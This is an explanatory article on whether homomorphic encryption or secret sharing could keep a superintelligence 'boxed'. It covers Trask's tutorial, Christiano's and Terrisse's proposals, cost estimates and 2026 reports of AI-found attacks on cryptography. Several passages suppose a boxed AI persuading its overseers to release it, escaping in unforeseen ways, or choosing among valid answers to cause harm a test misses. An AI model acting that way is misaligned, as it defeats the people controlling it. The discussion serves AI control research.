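*Logistic regression over encrypted data from fully homomorphic encryption* (2018) measured how long training took when both the data and the model were encrypted. The model was a simple one with no hidden layers, like the one Bowditch and colleagues used. Ten rounds of training took 48.76 hours, and a version with cruder approximations took 27.10 hours. The results were nearly as good as without encryption. In the slower version, the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training.

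Party A can read its own data, which should save some of that time, but a network with hidden layers would add to it. Trask's network processed two reviews a second, but its code left out the noise and the modulus. A secure version would need both, so it would run more slowly.

Dahl's version with secret sharing relies on three parties never colluding, because they could read the network if they combined their shares. Under Trask's plan, the company trusts the mathematics instead, but A has to do much more computing.

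## Whether encryption could keep a superintelligence under control

Trask's case for control has three premises: nobody can read the AI's outputs without the secret key, outputs that nobody can read have no effect on the world, and a human with the key decides what to decrypt. If all three are true, a superintelligence can do only what the key holder allows, however capable it becomes.

The outputs are unreadable if the encryption is sound and the key stays out of reach. Trask's demonstration falls short of this because it decrypts predictions during training. Encrypted computation also avoids a common leak through running time. An ordinary program may finish early when it finds an answer, which reveals that it found one. A program running on ciphertexts cannot detect when it has found the answer, so it performs the same additions and multiplications every time.

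iamtrask wrote only that encrypted predictions "presumably" have no impact on the world, and for predictions that is about right. Suppose someone connected an encrypted network to a robot arm without the key. The motors would receive numbers that look random, and the arm would twitch about in the same aimless way whatever the network had computed. It might break a window, but the network could not choose which one.

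In Trask's plan, the company decrypts all of the network's weights each time the network passes from one party to the next, and the tutorial also suggests decrypting them after training so that the network runs faster. Yet the tutorial describes unlocking the AI as "releasing it on the world". If the AI were dangerous, this routine would remove the encryption that was meant to contain it at the first handover. The company could instead use key switching to move the network to a new key, which never exposes the weights, but it could then no longer inspect the network between parties.

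The human's choice of whether to decrypt a prediction also offers limited protection, because the key holder must decide before they can read it. At that point, they know only what data went in and what kind of answer to expect.

### What the network learns about the world

iamtrask claimed that the outside world is encrypted from the AI's point of view, but this is not true of the network in the tutorial. If it were, it would be an important safeguard, since an AI that knew nothing about people could hardly manipulate them.

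That network trains on unencrypted data, and its predictions, errors and weights have their true values inside the ciphertexts. People who look at the machine cannot read these values, but the computation still uses them, so the network ends up with the weights it would have had without encryption, apart from small inaccuracies due to rounding and the polynomial.

The film-review network could not have reached 81% accuracy without learning from the reviews. A superintelligence trained the same way on a library of psychology books would learn psychology.

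One reader in the 2017 LessWrong discussion thought Trask had described the method's main advantage in his remark. The reader argued that an AI that cannot read its own sensors cannot know whether an action serves its goals. Such an AI might well be harmless, but it couldn't learn either, because learning requires an error signal that reflects the right answers. The trainer can limit what an AI knows by choosing its data, and that works just as well without encryption.

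### Early reactions

Another LessWrong reader liked the tutorial's idea and demonstration, but thought it was wrong to offer it as an answer to the control problem. The reader argued that people could not reason about what a superintelligent neural network was trying to achieve. Even if they used it only to answer questions, it might still persuade them to let it out, or escape in some less direct way they had not foreseen. A third reader thought the method might work for an AI with no talent for persuasion, though somebody might be foolish enough to hand over the key without being asked.

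The tutorial lists control over a superintelligence as a benefit in its own right, which doesn't support the reader who thought Trask had never meant to solve the control problem. That reading made the proposal sound more modest and easier to accept.

In a 2018 survey of the literature on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Everitt, Lea and Hutter listed homomorphic encryption as one way to "box" an AGI, meaning to restrict its contact with the world. They cited Trask and explained that an operator with the key can choose when to decrypt the AI's predictions and actions. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* quotes the passage, which describes the option but does not test it.

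The idea was also older than the tutorial. In 2010, Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed running an untrusted AI entirely under fully homomorphic encryption. People would see the AI's answer only if it passed an automatic test, which would also run on encrypted data.

### What happens after decryption

The automatic test addresses a gap in Trask's version, where a person reads the decrypted output without any check on it first. An answer can be wrong, or correct but chosen to influence the reader, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at producing both kinds.

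For some questions, a test can show whether the AI's answer is right. If someone asks for the factors of 9,991 and the AI answers 97 and 103, a computer can multiply them to check. The AI also had no choice about what to answer, because those are the only two prime factors. Christiano pointed out that when a question has several good answers, the AI can influence people by choosing among them. For example, a thousand different molecules might pass a test for killing cancer cells, and the AI could pick one that also causes some harm the test doesn't cover.

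Keeping answers short also helps. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which is too little to hold an argument, but twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. Terrisse, whose 2023 plan quotes the survey, told a reader who asked about a 65,536-bit output that it was enough for 8,192 characters of text and more than enough to persuade someone.

Encryption also does not give an AI good aims. A network that learns the wrong goal while encrypted will still pursue it once decrypted, and until then nobody without the key can examine it for signs of trouble. Terrisse accepted this, but argued that if someone is going to run a superintelligence anyway, it is better to run it in a box than outside one, even if nobody ever decrypts any of its output. That argument is coherent, but a box whose output is never decrypted cannot provide the cures for cancer that Trask hoped for.

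Many useful systems have to act as well as answer questions. An AI that writes software runs its code, reads the error messages and tries again. If it takes 1,000 steps and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take almost 17 hours. The company could have a program decrypt every step automatically, but then the encryption would no longer restrain the AI. One could instead reserve the method for rare questions worth a long wait. In a later forum comment, Christiano doubted that this would matter much. He expected companies to deploy AI systems widely, with plenty of opportunity to cause trouble, well before an AI used in such a limited way could transform anything.

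### The power of the key holder

Trask thought the key would create a "valuable power imbalance" between a user and a superintelligence. It would also create an equal imbalance between that user and everyone else. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, a LessWrong post of August 2024, argues that this could be as dangerous as no containment, because misuse of a superintelligence may be as bad as a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

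The post's remedy is to split the key among several parties. One standard method hides a secret number as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 5, the owner might pick the line y = 5 + 3x and give three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One person alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, but any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the 5. With more people and a more complicated curve, the owner can require any number of them to agree.

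This protects against a single rogue key holder, but not against a group that agrees to misuse the AI. The parties also have to be willing to share power, and an organisation that has just spent a fortune building a superintelligence may not be.

The encryption that keeps party A from stealing a model would also keep an inspector from examining it. In *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse worried that someone with a fast enough scheme could train a superintelligence on rented computers without the computers' owner or a regulator being able to see what it was. Terrisse guessed that the authorities would catch most such people earlier, since writing the program takes more people and time than training it, but still considered stopping the research.

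### Whether the encryption would hold

Practical homomorphic schemes all depend on some mathematical problem being hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a superintelligence, or people with its help, might find a way to solve them. Terrisse, who had learned of Trask's tutorial from the 2018 survey, wanted a box that didn't depend on such assumptions.

One way to encrypt a message is to toss a coin for each bit and flip the bit if the coin lands heads. A 1 in the result is equally likely to have come from a 0 or a 1, so someone who didn't see the coins couldn't recover the message even with unlimited computing power. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, published on 31 December 2023, proposed using the researcher Min Liang's quantum version of this method, which was supposed to allow any computation on the encrypted data. It would need a quantum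 computer, but would make programs at most three times slower.

About four months later, Terrisse's follow-up showed that Liang's scheme leaks. One basic operation on quantum computers flips a second bit only if the first bit is 1. When someone applied it to an encrypted pair of ordinary bits, the ciphertext changed only if the first bit was 1, so anyone watching could read that bit. Terrisse repaired the scheme for some operations, but not enough to run every program.

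In July 2026 Terrisse abandoned homomorphic encryption. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* instead splits a program among three computers, using lines like the one above, much as Dahl had split Trask's network in 2017. A single share reveals nothing, however powerful the computer holding it, but anyone who combines two of the three shares can read everything. A demonstration ran the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, about three times slower than the unprotected version, but all three shares were on one machine, so the figure leaves out the delay of sending messages between distant computers.

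Terrisse put the chance that a superintelligence could find a flaw in a box at around 95%, even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that the box was sound, because equipment can leak information that the encryption is meant to hide. Terrisse never claimed that a proof of secrecy would be enough.

### Attacks found by AI in 2026

This worry became less hypothetical in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key at the smallest size from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026).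 The model also made an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster, but neither result affects homomorphic encryption.

A result Anthropic published on 30 November comes closer. It concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which give rise to the learning-with-errors problem. Smart pointed out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that fully homomorphic encryption also relies on this problem. Many schemes use a structured version called ring learning with errors, where the numbers follow a regular pattern that makes the arithmetic faster. An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern, and three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

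Nobody can use the attack at present. Attacking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the four papers Anthropic released that day support the security of lattice encryption.

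The consequences for a homomorphic scheme depend on the problem behind it.

| Scheme | Problem it relies on | Effect of the November result |
|---|---|---|
| Integer-vector scheme (Trask's tutorial) | Learning with errors, without the regular pattern | None, though the scheme has other weaknesses |
| FV and CKKS | Ring learning with errors | A quantum attack in theory, far from practical |
| Paillier | Factoring large numbers | None, though a large quantum computer could already break it by known methods |

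The result could matter more in the long run for FV and CKKS than for the US standards. The attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured block of numbers, which the standards fix at 256. Homomorphic schemes usually use blocks of several thousand or more because they need room for noise. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential.

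On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found other weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the companies did not name the algorithms but said the US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Those standards rely on structured lattices, as FV and CKKS do, so there is no sign yet that these weaknesses affect either scheme.

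The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought this could be the perfect time for AI to become good at breaking encryption schemes, since the world is only now choosing its new ones. The schemes that survive will deserve more trust. But Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on, and a superintelligence is the system most likely to do that. An encrypted AI could not easily exploit such a discovery, because its solution would be encrypted like the rest of its output. The danger would come from anyone who used another powerful AI to decrypt this one.

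### What it would cost

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, later revised as *FHE Can't Save Us*, argues that cost alone rules the method out. It estimates that fully homomorphic encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary processing, so a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion to $100 trillion. The original version expressed hope that special hardware might one day reduce the overhead to a factor of 10 or less, while the revised version gives a factor of 10 to 100.

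The post also gives an unreliable formula for how the required computation grows: λ⁴ · 2ᴸ, where λ measures the strength of the encryption and L is the depth, the number of operations that must happen in sequence. At a depth of 100, the second factor alone is about 10³⁰, far beyond the post's own range. Gentry's bootstrapping prevents this growth because each removal of noise takes a fixed amount of computation, and a computation that is twice as deep needs roughly twice as many removals. In 2012, Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan described a scheme in which the computation per operation grows roughly with the cube of the depth, and a version with bootstrapping in which it does not depend on the depth. *AEGIS* (2026) is about running transformers, the deep networks behind chatbots, under encryption on several graphics processors, which would be infeasible if the formula were right.

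The argument about cost does not depend on the formula. Few companies would pay even ten times as much to train a model they could not freely use, and a competitor that skipped the encryption would finish first. A government could require encryption, but it would have to persuade other governments to do the same.

Christiano came to a similar view. In the later comment, he recalled being mostly amused by the 2010 idea, before he got seriously into AI safety, and thought that even a tenfold overhead would probably be too much. Ordinary isolation and caution about how people use an AI's answers, and how far they let it pursue plans that nobody understands, would add far less overhead.

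That comparison weakens Trask's case, because a company that owns its computers can keep an AI's outputs from the public by locking the machine in a room with no network connection. Homomorphic encryption adds the most when somebody else owns the machine, and then it mainly prevents theft of the AI.

### Trask's later work

Trask still connected encryption with AI safety in 2018. O'Reilly's description of his conference talk that year presented homomorphic encryption as one of the "fundamental tools of technical AI safety". The others were secure multi-party computation, where several computers work on data that none of them can read; federated learning, where the data stay with their owners during training; and differential privacy, where random changes to the results hide any one person's data. The talk ended with a demonstration that kept both the data and the model encrypted during training.

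By then, a note had been added to the tutorial directing readers to PySyft, OpenMined's software library. An early copy of the library's code is titled *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, which comes close to describing what was built by hand in the tutorial. Later versions included other methods alongside homomorphic encryption, and TWIML's *Secure and Private Deep Learning with Pysyft* quotes OpenMined's aim as making the world "more privacy-preserving" by giving more people access to private AI tools.

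By 2020 privacy had become Trask's main subject. He began *Privacy Preserving AI*, a lecture at MIT, by asking whether one can answer questions using data one cannot see. In 2017 he had kept the weights secret and left the data open, but the lecture was about keeping the data secret, for uses such as medical diagnosis and scientific research.
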